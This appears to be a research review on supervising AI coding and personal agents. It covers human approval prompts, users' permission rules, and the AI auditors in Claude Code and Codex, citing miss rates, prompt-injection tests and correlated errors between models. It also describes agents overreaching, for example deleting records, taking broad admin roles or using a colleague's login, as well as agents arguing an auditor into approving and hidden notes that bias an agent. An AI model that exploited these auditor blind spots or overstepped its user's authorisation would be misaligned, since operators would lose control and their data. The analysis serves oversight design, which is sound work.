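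Blocking all ten actions automatically would have stopped every case of overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. Participants completed 96.9% of the necessary actions, which means they approved about 89% of the prompts for those three. So they could tell necessary actions from overreach to some extent, but not nearly well enough to preserve the model's perfect record on overreach.

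Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 didn't increase the share of overreach that people blocked here, and the observed share was slightly lower. But neither number is likely to exhaust anyone, so people might still read prompts more carefully if they saw ten instead of several hundred.

### Why the users' own rules did worst

Yan's participants mostly wrote rules that left the decision for later, although rules written in advance ought to protect people from decisions they make in a hurry. Of their 140 rules, 114 (81%) were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow".

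People approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that "ask" rules turned into prompts. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so about nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead in this group had a person's explicit approval. Some approvals contradicted people's earlier answers. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked them how they wanted an assistant to handle examples like these. When people had answered "never" but then chosen an "ask" rule, they approved the action 24 times out of 56.

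People preferred "ask" partly because the categories were broad. A ban on all spending would have stopped the lounge pass, but also the airport ride, and "never" rules did block 11 necessary actions in the study. However, 23 of the 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, which the assistant didn't need to access. Their choice was reasonable because they couldn't have known this when they wrote the rules, but a ban would have worked better than a prompt.

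It is less clear why people with rules approved more of the overreach they saw (67%) than people without them. Those with a "never" rule didn't see the actions it covered, so only people more open to those actions were asked to approve them. That can't fully explain the difference, because the group with rules also blocked less overreach in total, even counting automatic blocks. Participants may have felt that the rules had already dealt with anything serious, but Yan didn't test this.

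Recruitment is another reason for caution. Yan initially assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more people for the rules group only. Among the usable participants from the original round, only 16 had written rules, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. That split is surprisingly uneven, and if the extra setup step made some people give up, those who stayed may have been unusual. The later recruits didn't create the result, however. In the original sample, people with rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, compared with 20 points less in the full sample. The gap between the rules group and the model group was less certain, and was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

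How well an "ask" rule for emails protects the charity depends on how attentive the manager is when the prompt appears. A ban on sending the donor list outside the charity would decide that case in advance, but only if the manager thinks of it before it comes up.

### Why the catch rates differ so much

Professional testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while people from outside the software industry stopped 59.6% of overreach. Two other sources help explain this. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on 409,000 decisions from about 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock.

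| What people were doing | Share of requests that were harmful | Harmful requests stopped |
| :-- | :-- | --: |
| Coding, with prompts along the way | One per session | 13.6% |
| Supervising an assistant for a simulated day | 7 in 18 | 59.6% |
| Reviewing requests with a conventional prompt | 6 in 12 | 45.0% |
| Reviewing requests with the consequence spelled out | 6 in 12 | 75.8% |
| Playing a game about catching threats | About 1 in 3 | About 66% |

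People did worst when harmful requests were rare and reviewing requests wasn't their main job. Anthropic's testers were writing code, and the approval prompts interrupted them. Yan's participants only had to make decisions, and their instructions compared the role to supervising a new assistant. They also had good reason to be suspicious of the assistant's next request after it had tried to read their bank transactions and post about their trip.

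The game's results suggest that many people can recognise a dangerous command if they are looking for one, and that ignorance isn't the main reason Anthropic's testers caught so few. Players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, while Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the commands that the company considered clearly dangerous. The players were volunteers with an interest in the subject, and the commands weren't the same, but a gap this wide is hard to explain by skill alone.

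People concentrating on a task can also miss an agent's deception. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic jobs to do with an agent, such as choosing the best candidate from a pile of applications. Without telling participants or mentioning security, they arranged for the agent to deceive its user. In the hiring task, for example, a hidden note in one application could bias the agent's recommendation. Only 8.6% of participants noticed that something was wrong, although 75.3% felt confident that they could spot the risks of AI. This figure is not in the table because it measures whether people noticed a deception, not whether they refused a prompt.

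The wording of the prompt also matters, because a shell command often doesn't make its effect as clear as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" does. The command players missed most often in the game was "npm run analyze", which they approved 64.7% of the time. It runs whatever script a project has stored as "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside address. The script's text was on the screen just above the prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds the same weakness outside games. It links 31 of 290 incident reports to prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, users had turned the prompts off.

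Hossain and colleagues varied what the prompt contained. With a short description of the action, people stopped 45% of unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action raised this to 56.7%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log raised it to 67.5%. People stopped 75.8% when the prompt combined the same facts as the log into one statement of what the action would do, though the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance.

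People took longer to decide when they had better information. The typical decision took 33 seconds with the best prompt and 16 with the short one, so forty prompts would take 22 minutes instead of about 11. People also approved fewer harmless requests with the best prompt, 85.8% instead of 91.7%.

Finally, the studies defined mistakes differently. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned tasks as overreach, whether or not the participant minded. One such action was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, and 88% of the participants asked to approve every action allowed it. Excluding that call raises the share of overreach they blocked from 59.6% to about 68%, which makes the contrast with Anthropic's testers even greater.

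None of these experiments varied how rare the harmful requests were while holding everything else constant, so we can't tell how much of the gap each cause explains. The charity's manager falls somewhere between the two groups. The emails are in plain language and the manager knows the donors, which should make mistakes easier to catch. But the manager has other work to do, and most of the agent's requests will be fine.

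Neither experiment tested a manager who sees two prompts a week and reads both properly. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Its experiment doesn't contradict this advice, because it measured what people do with one bad prompt among many ordinary ones, not how well they examine a rare request that they know is important.

### What a 97% approval rate means

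Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use; its earlier figure was 93%. The rate could be this high because people click without reading, or because they read carefully and nearly every request is harmless.

Suppose the charity's agent makes 1,000 requests and four of them are harmful. A careful manager refuses those four and 26 others because an email is badly worded or the timing is wrong. A careless manager refuses 30 requests at random, which stops an average of about one harmful request in every eight batches of 1,000. Both managers approve 97% of requests, so telling them apart requires knowing which requests were harmful, as a tester does after planting a harmful command.

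Harmful requests seem to be rare. When Anthropic ran its auditor on 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work, the auditor blocked only 0.4% of them. An attentive person could therefore approve well over 97% of ordinary prompts, so the approval rate is much weaker evidence of inattention than the experiment is. In the experiment, testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, compared with the 3% of prompts that users refuse in ordinary work. The groups are different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people still pay a little attention.

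Users push back far more on plans, approving only 61% of those that Claude Code proposes. A plan is written in ordinary language and comes before the work starts, so it's easier to judge than the fortieth command. But people also have more opinions about plans, and many will reject one because they want something different, not because they have found a danger in it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of those about how to do it. The charity's manager might send back a plan that covers the wrong year, then approve the corrected version without asking how the agent will decide which donors are duplicates.

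In a survey of software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate how careful they are, so actual review may be less careful than these figures suggest.

Some of the inattention in the same survey was selective. About three-quarters of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Some interviewees paid less attention when the agent was in a sandbox. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, provided that dangerous requests look dangerous, but it fails for a command like "npm run analyze", which looks like routine work.

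### Rules that remove the prompts

Many users respond to frequent prompts by getting rid of them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had a rule allowing shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It reports that 5% allow any shell command, while another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad, such as allowing every Python script. It also found that 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

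Yan's participants, by contrast, chose "ask" for most of their rules. They weren't developers, but they also wrote their rules before seeing any prompts. People may be more willing to give a permanent answer after answering the same question two hundred times. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which they said defeated the point of being faster.

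An allow rule written in that mood is a poor record of what the user wants, because the user may trust the commands or may only want the prompts to stop. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, and the same caution applies to rules. If the charity's software offered to stop asking about deletions because the manager had approved the last fifty, it would be treating approvals given at a glance as permanent permission.

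Allow rules remove the prompts that a user finds most routine, so the remaining prompts should contain a higher share of doubtful requests, yet users still approve 97% of them.

### Stopping the agent without a prompt

People can catch an agent's mistakes by interrupting it as well as by refusing a prompt. Anthropic found in February 2026 that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than new users but also interrupt more often. If watching the work is a better use of attention than answering prompts, a low catch rate at the prompt would matter less.

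The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from a person. At the time, Claude Code also asked for approval by default, which steered new users towards prompts. A user who has turned the prompts off can't refuse one, so some interruptions may replace refusals. People who keep using Claude Code for hundreds of sessions may have been more inclined to intervene from the start.

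Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test the code before releasing it. The charity's manager has no equivalent test for whether two donors are the same person.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent figures from almost 18,000 coding sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. These users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. They therefore objected to what the agent had already done about ten times as often as they interrupted it.

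That much oversight counts against the idea that users accept whatever an agent gives them. But people object most easily to problems they can see. In sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code that users kept, the code introduced about 3.2 times as many security weaknesses per line as in sessions where the person and the agent wrote it together. The projects may have differed in other ways, and the count comes from an automatic scanner, but weaknesses still got through even though these users weren't passive.

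## How much does an AI auditor catch, and what does it miss?

In the experiment where human testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, Claude Code's auditor blocked 89%. Published miss rates for the auditors in Claude Code and Codex range from under 1% to 81%. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions an auditor lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Both depend on which actions reach the auditor, what it can read, and how clearly the operator said what they wanted.

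### How Claude Code's auditor decides

Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026. Under the current rules, each action goes through a fixed series of checks, and the first one that applies settles the matter:

1. The user's own rules can allow the action, refuse it or force a permission prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules.
2. Claude Code allows actions that only read, and most edits in the working folder. Edits to certain protected files still go to the auditor.
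3. Nearly everything else goes to the auditor, including most shell commands and network requests.

The auditor works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. Actions that pass the filter go ahead. If the filter blocks an action, the model rereads the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions pass the filter, so Claude Code seldom runs the slower second stage.

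At both stages, the auditor reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. According to Anthropic, Claude Code withholds the agent's own messages because an agent can argue persuasively for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user implicitly approved it earlier, and the auditor might accept the argument. Anthropic says it also withholds tool results because files and web pages can contain hostile instructions, which can't influence an auditor that never reads them. These limits apply when Claude Code itself sends the audit requests. In many current sessions, Anthropic instead checks actions on its servers, as part of the main model's requests.

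Anthropic also varied how much the auditor saw. The auditor got worse at catching overreach when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results. An auditor that saw only the tool calls missed the least overreach, but it blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

Withholding the tool results can keep the auditor from noticing the agent's mistakes. In the charity example, the auditor would read the manager's request to clean up last year's records and the command that deletes some of them, but not the records themselves, so it couldn't notice that two "duplicates" have different dates of birth. It could judge whether the manager asked for a deletion, but it would have little basis for judging whether the agent picked the right records.

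### How Codex's auditor decides

Codex's auditor reviews only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. These arise when a command needs wider permissions, the sandbox blocks a network connection, an edit falls outside the permitted folders, or the agent tries to open a new website.

The auditor is another Codex agent whose only job is to approve or deny that request. According to OpenAI, it reads the user's messages, the primary's visible messages, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action proposed, but not the primary's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. This evidence might help it notice the conflicting dates of birth, but it is also exposed to the explanations and hostile text that Anthropic keeps from its auditor. The two companies tested their auditors on different cases, so their figures don't show which choice works better.

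After a denial, the primary receives the auditor's reasons and an instruction to find a safer way or ask the user, and not to pursue the same result by another route. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the auditor reviews the retry too and may deny it again.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains why OpenAI gave this decision to a separate agent. Training rewards the primary agent for finishing the task, which puts pressure on it to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The auditor isn't under that pressure because it has no task to finish. In April 2026 it ran on GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort, although in OpenAI's tests more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user intended.

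### Fewer false alarms, more misses

At launch, Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for both stages together:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Real overreach missed (52 actions) | Synthetic data leaks missed (1,000 attempts) |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look covers only actions the filter has flagged, so it can clear false alarms but can't catch anything the filter missed. It can also let through some harmful actions that the filter had correctly flagged.

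Whether this is a good trade depends on how common overreach is. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are overreach, the filter alone would block about 850 harmless actions and miss 0.7 of the overreaching ones. Both stages together would block 40 harmless actions and miss 1.7 overreaching ones. The second stage then removes about 810 false alarms for each extra miss, which seems reasonable for everyday coding.

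It seems less reasonable for a script that deletes donor records. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the agent reads the reason for the block and tries another approach. A designer could make the cautious filter's decision final for a few irreversible actions, and accept that it would wrongly block about one harmless deletion in twelve.

The 17% is also uncertain. It represents about nine misses in 52 actions, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which an auditor may also find harder to catch.

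### When "clean up" counts as permission

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the auditor correctly identified that the command would delete something or overwrite shared work, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The agent tried to overwrite the project's history, and the auditor treated the request as consent, although the user had never mentioned overwriting history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the auditor treated that approval as permission for later actions too.

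The charity manager's instruction, "Clean up last year's records", is of this kind. It might cover deleting duplicates, or it might only mean fixing the spelling. The auditor can see that deletion is irreversible, but it can't tell from the transcript what the manager intended, however good it is at recognising dangerous commands.

Specific requests are easier to check. At Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The auditor blocked the choice because the role went far beyond the request.

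Anthropic said at launch that it had tried rewording the auditor's instructions and hadn't found a change that did more good than harm. Under the current documentation, a user who wants to lift a block has to name the action and what specifically makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action. So "you can delete things" shouldn't release the charity's script, while "delete the 14 records on this list" might. The figures Anthropic has published since launch come from planted commands, synthetic attacks and flagged sessions, and don't measure how often the auditor still mistakes a vague request for consent.

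### Newer and harder tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) independently tested this weakness with 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the user left open which things the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. The researchers judged 253 actions that changed something, and found that auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation.

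Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which skip the auditor. But the auditor also missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did review. It blocked about 30% of those and 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these requests its verdicts gave almost no information about whether an action was harmful. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous requests, and ordinary work contains many clearer ones, but the charity's instruction was similarly ambiguous.

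Results on clearer dangers are much better. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the auditor, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. On these unseen attacks, the auditor caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

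OpenAI tested its auditor on synthetic cases because its employees' real work contains too few dangerous actions. The table adds these results to the later ones for Claude Code:

| Auditor and date | What it had to catch | Cases | Missed |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | --: |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | Overreach after ambiguous requests | 253 actions, some of them harmless | 81.0% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Planted dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% |
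| Claude Code, August 2026 | Apollo's attacks, after strengthening | Not published | 7% (12% before) |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic overreach | Not published | 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | Not published | 0.7% |

The last figure covers attacks that run malicious code, expose secrets or upload data. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, the miss rate rose to 9.8%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the auditor allowed most of the extra cases because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. An organization using the auditor might consider similar cases more serious, for example if a charity's donor records were deleted or altered.

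A low success rate for prompt injection can be due to the agent's own resistance rather than the auditor. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against several agents, in a test that Anthropic commissioned. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no auditor, so the auditor had almost nothing to catch.

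The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show more clearly what an auditor adds, because the attacks worked on it more often. They succeeded 137 times with full access and 42 times with Codex's auditor, which is a large reduction but much smaller than a 0.7% miss rate would suggest. OpenAI released a new version of its auditor shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the current version may do better.

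### Three prompts in 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how rarely an audited agent needs a person with a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
| :-- | --: |
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the auditor | 720 |
| – Auditor approved | 713 |
| – Auditor denied, and the primary found a safer way | 4 |
| – Auditor denied, and the primary stopped to ask the user | 3 |

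With manual approval, the user would have faced all 720 requests, or 240 times as many.

The user here had to decide on three actions and was out of the loop for the other 9,997. At this rate, if the charity's agent took 200 actions a day, the manager would get three requests in ten working weeks. They would have good reason to read each one carefully, since requests would be rare and the auditor would already have objected to the action. But they would also come to each request unprepared, after weeks without one.

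Any harmful actions the auditor missed are among the 713 it approved. If all seven denials were correct and the auditor catches 90.3% of overreach, there were about 7.8 harmful requests and it missed about 0.8 of them. With the 17% miss rate of Claude Code's auditor, it would have missed 1.4. Roughly one harmful action would then go ahead for every three that reach the user. The true number of misses is lower if some denials were false alarms, and higher if the agent did damage inside the sandbox, which the auditor doesn't check.

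The number of misses also depends on how the primary agent behaves. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 real coding sessions short and had a model continue each one towards a situation that might tempt an agent to overstep. They tested three agents in three situations. Overreach appeared in 1% to 94% of the sessions, depending more on the situation than on the agent. For example, agents rarely used a colleague's login after their own had failed. Most of the overreach was mild.

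An auditor with a fixed 17% miss rate would let through one or two cases per thousand sessions at the bottom of that range and about 160 at the top. The number can also change when a new model becomes the primary agent. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

### Does an auditor reduce harm in real use?

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it scored at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 is the level of deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

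Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they are hard to interpret. For example, each mode could have 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful, and the safety system could flag all 63 in each mode. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total, the harmful share is 6.3%. If it flags 2,625 auto mode sessions, the share is 2.4%. The comparison looks the same as Anthropic's, even though the auditor in this example has prevented nothing.

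Auto mode could produce more flags for harmless reasons. The system might flag an attempt that was blocked before it did any damage, and auto mode lets agents work for longer, which leaves more to flag. The bias could also run the other way. To settle the question, Anthropic would need to publish the total number of sessions in each mode and the number its system flagged, and to grade a random sample of the unflagged ones.

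The number of denials doesn't measure how much harm the auditor prevents. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, include a denial, and presents this as evidence that the auditor is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a one in ten chance of at least one denial, so false alarms alone could produce that figure.

OpenAI has some anecdotal evidence of its own. It investigated a handful of cases after users reported that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said this happened most often when the model had full access, with no sandbox and no auditor (quoted in Willison, 2026). We don't know how many people use that setting, so it's hard to say how much protection the auditor gives.

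### Do models make the same mistakes?

Models tend to fail on the same things, so more errors get past both a primary and its auditor than if their mistakes were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, especially if the models are accurate or share characteristics. Using different companies' models doesn't guarantee different mistakes, since one pair with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

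Adding more models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Models can also be confident in the mistakes they share. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and several Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answer with high confidence, but that comparison covered only 46 questions, and the overlap wasn't statistically significant.

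Reviewing code is closer to an auditor's job than answering exam questions is. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight models 265 real code changes, each of which had introduced a security flaw into widely used software. The best model found 78.1% of the flaws and the worst 32.5%. All eight missed the same 23. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of flaws missed by all eight would be about 0.05. Much of this overlap is probably due to some flaws being hard for any reviewer to find, but whatever the reason, a system using any two of these models as checkers would have missed those 23 flaws too.

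In 68% of the misses, the model had pointed to a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. A wrong reason may still lead to the right decision if the auditor only blocks or allows, but it matters more when the auditor passes its concerns to a person. If a manager hears that a deletion script is too slow, when its actual flaw is that it merges relatives' records, the manager may approve it once someone has made it faster.

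### Choosing an auditor from the same family

Each deployed auditor comes from the same model family as the agent it checks. Claude Code's auditor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, and the audit requests that Claude Code itself sends now go to Sonnet 5 by default. OpenAI uses a GPT model to check a GPT model.

In Yang and colleagues' results, a model and its predecessor missed many of the same flaws. GPT-6 sol missed 63 of the 265 flaws, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, found only four of those. The older model found 56% of all the flaws, so it would have found about 35 of the 63 if the two models' errors were independent. By contrast, the four best models came from four different companies, and together they found 241 flaws, compared with 207 for the best one alone. This comparison is partly unfair because GPT-5.6 sol is weaker than those four. The models also all reviewed the same code,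 whereas an auditor reviews what the primary did. Still, a model's overall catch rate can be a poor guide to how many flaws it would find that another model missed, and Gu's rule picks the auditor by win rate, which doesn't even measure the catch rate.

An AI auditor may also rate a similar model's work too highly. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that behaved like them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

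One cause of leniency is easy to avoid by running the audit in a fresh conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and actions for correctness or risk. A model often rated its own work more favourably when the work appeared earlier in the same conversation as its own turn. In one setting, this made it five times as likely to approve code that contained a planted security problem. The bias largely disappeared when the model saw the same work in a fresh conversation, even if it was told that it was the author. Claude Code and Codex both make the audit a separate request, which should avoid most of this bias but doesn't fix gaps in knowledge that the two models share.

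OpenAI has checked whether its models are more lenient when they review their own code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a code reviewer that uses the same underlying model as the code writer. Programmers changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on work written entirely by Codex, and after 53% of its comments on work by people. The reviewer also found a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code than in people's code. This may be because it misses the same problems as the writer, or just because the two kinds of code contain different bugs. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both, and is more concerned that teams will treat a review that finds no problems as a guarantee that there are none.

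AI products vary widely in how often they review their own work. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) examined code changes that an AI agent wrote and an AI product reviewed. Copilot reviewed 95.7% of its own changes, while Claude Code reviewed 10 of its 2,052. Because these figures are by product, a review by another company's product may still have come from the same model that wrote the code.

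For overreach, the most important mistake may be a misreading of the operator's instructions that the agent and auditor share. An agent that takes "clean up" as permission to delete has misjudged what the manager agreed to, and an auditor from the same model family may read the phrase the same way. The published tests don't compare model families on this point, but the charity could run a small test itself. It would collect a few dozen of its own vague instructions, have the manager mark which actions each one permits, and count how many of the unpermitted actions each candidate auditor lets through.

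## How can a switching design keep the operator aware of the mode?

The most direct remedy for mode confusion is a clearer signal when the mode changes. Pilots often miss changes that appear only as a short text label because they are looking somewhere else. Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000) describes an experiment in which Aaron Sklar and Nadine Sarter tested vibration as a signal. They had 21 flight instructors use a simulator in which the automation sometimes changed its status by itself. A third of the instructors had only visual signals, a third had only vibrations from a device on the wrist, and the rest had both.

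Instructors with only visual signals noticed 83% of the changes, while both groups with the wrist device noticed nearly all of them. The groups with the device were also faster, by about a second for most events and about three seconds for one. They sometimes missed a vibration because the arm wearing the device was busy with the controls. In another simulator study, Sarter and Mark Nikolic found that signals at the edge of the pilot's vision worked less well than vibration but much better than ordinary displays. The groups were small. A vibration also only signals that something has changed, so the pilot still has to find out what changed and know what the new mode does.

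A signal can make people trust automation more without making them more aware of its mode, which is a poor result if their job is to catch its mistakes. *Different feedback strategies* tested a partly automated car that moved its body slightly to inform the driver. Drivers trusted this car more and found it more reliable, but the study found no difference in how well they knew which function was active or in how they monitored.

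Advance notice can help by giving the operator time to put other work aside. *Beyond mere take-over requests* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) studied 41 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself while they did a task on a tablet. If pedestrians were crossing ahead, the car asked the driver to take over when it was five seconds from hitting them. On one drive, drivers also heard "Please monitor" seven seconds before that request. With the notice, they looked up at the road, took over sooner, kept a larger safety margin and reported a lower workload.

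On a final drive, drivers got the notice but no take-over request. They responded later than before, and some didn't respond at all, apparently because they were waiting for the request. A charity manager who is notified of a deletion might likewise wait for the permission prompt and miss a script that runs without one. Notices also lose their effect if they rarely lead to anything, as Tijerina and colleagues found in a driving study that Lu and colleagues cite.

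The car could give notice early because the crossing was marked on the map, whether or not anyone was crossing. An agent's plan could allow similarly early notice, since it lists a deletion well before the agent carries it out.

A router that picks a mode for each action might change modes forty times in an hour, which is too many alerts for a manager to follow. The manager mainly needs to hear about changes to the rules, especially when approval prompts are about to stop, because nothing else draws attention to that. An alert that says "Emails to donors will now go out without your approval" is clearer than one that says "audited mode on". This advice is a judgement based on the cockpit and car studies, which didn't involve AI agents.

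### Who may give the agent more freedom

Designers can also prevent some confusion by limiting who may change the mode. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes letting an agent switch immediately to a mode that gives it less authority, but requiring its owner's approval to switch to one that gives it more. In this design, software outside the agent holds the permissions, so the agent can request more authority but can't grant it to itself.

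Under this rule, most of the manager's mistakes about the mode should only cause delays. The manager would wrongly expect a prompt only if they had forgotten agreeing to the change or had agreed to it without realising.

It is easy to agree to a mode change by accident in Claude Code, because approving one email after repeated blocks also resumes auto mode. Yang's rule would work better with a separate question about the mode, so that the manager could approve the email without resuming auto mode.

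Reducing the automation's authority isn't always safe either. On Asiana flight 214, the automatic throttle stopped controlling the speed and the crew didn't realise they had to control it themselves. If the charity's agent drops to supervised mode halfway through a mailing, half the donors wait until someone notices the prompt. The agent can switch to less authority immediately, but the switch needs to be announced, and linked actions need a safe place to stop.

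Yang's paper is a design proposal and reports neither an implementation of the rule nor a controlled study with people. Kidwell's experiment with students supervising vehicles compared letting operators change the level of automation with letting software change it, so it doesn't test the rule either. The rule also adds a permission prompt, which people may approve as carelessly as they approve the others.

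### Checking larger pieces of work

An operator who gets fewer prompts can spend longer on each, but a late check can mean redoing more work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use agents that ran to the end before anyone checked the result. When something was wrong, people usually read the steps from the beginning until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

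Zhou and colleagues then wrote a model that chooses the checkpoints that minimise the user's expected time. If the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j, the expected time to finish is:

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × T(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + T(m − 1)]

T(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end. The sum covers every step m where the first error could occur. The user diagnoses the steps from i + 1 to m, and the agent redoes those from m to j.

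Suppose the charity's agent cleans the records in two batches, and a mistake in the first carries over to the second. Confirming a result takes the manager 1 minute, and inspecting a batch for errors takes 2 minutes. The table leaves out the time to explain a fix, which doesn't affect where the checks should go.

| Chance that a batch is right | Time to redo a batch | Check after each batch | Check only at the end |
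| --: | --: | --: | --: |
| 90% | 10 minutes | 4.9 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| 90% | 2 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

The extra check saves time only when the agent makes mistakes fairly often and takes a long time to redo its work.

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the model's checkpoints than with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the checkpoints. The simulation set the agents' accuracy and speed, which a real product would have to estimate. The experiment didn't test a prompt at every step, so it is better evidence for adding checks to an agent that runs without interruption than for removing some of them from an agent that stops at every step.

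The model accounts only for time, and it assumes the manager checks the work after it is done. Checking afterward works for edits, which the agent can redo, but the manager has to check an email before the agent sends it. Larger, less frequent reviews may also make the manager less aware of the mode, since each prompt is a reminder that the agent is waiting for approval, and one review a day gives only one reminder.

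### Stating the consequence

Hossain and colleagues, who found that people stop more unsafe requests when a prompt states what the action would do, based that prompt on four principles:

- Quote the user's original restriction word for word.
- Show the exact action and recipient from the software's own records, not the agent's description.
- Combine the action and its history into one statement of the consequence.
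- Link the statement to the events that support it, and show any gaps in the evidence.

For the charity, the statement might be "This file contains the home addresses of 212 donors, and the agent would send it to the printing company." This describes the action without labeling it a violation, so the manager still has to decide whether the printer should have the addresses.

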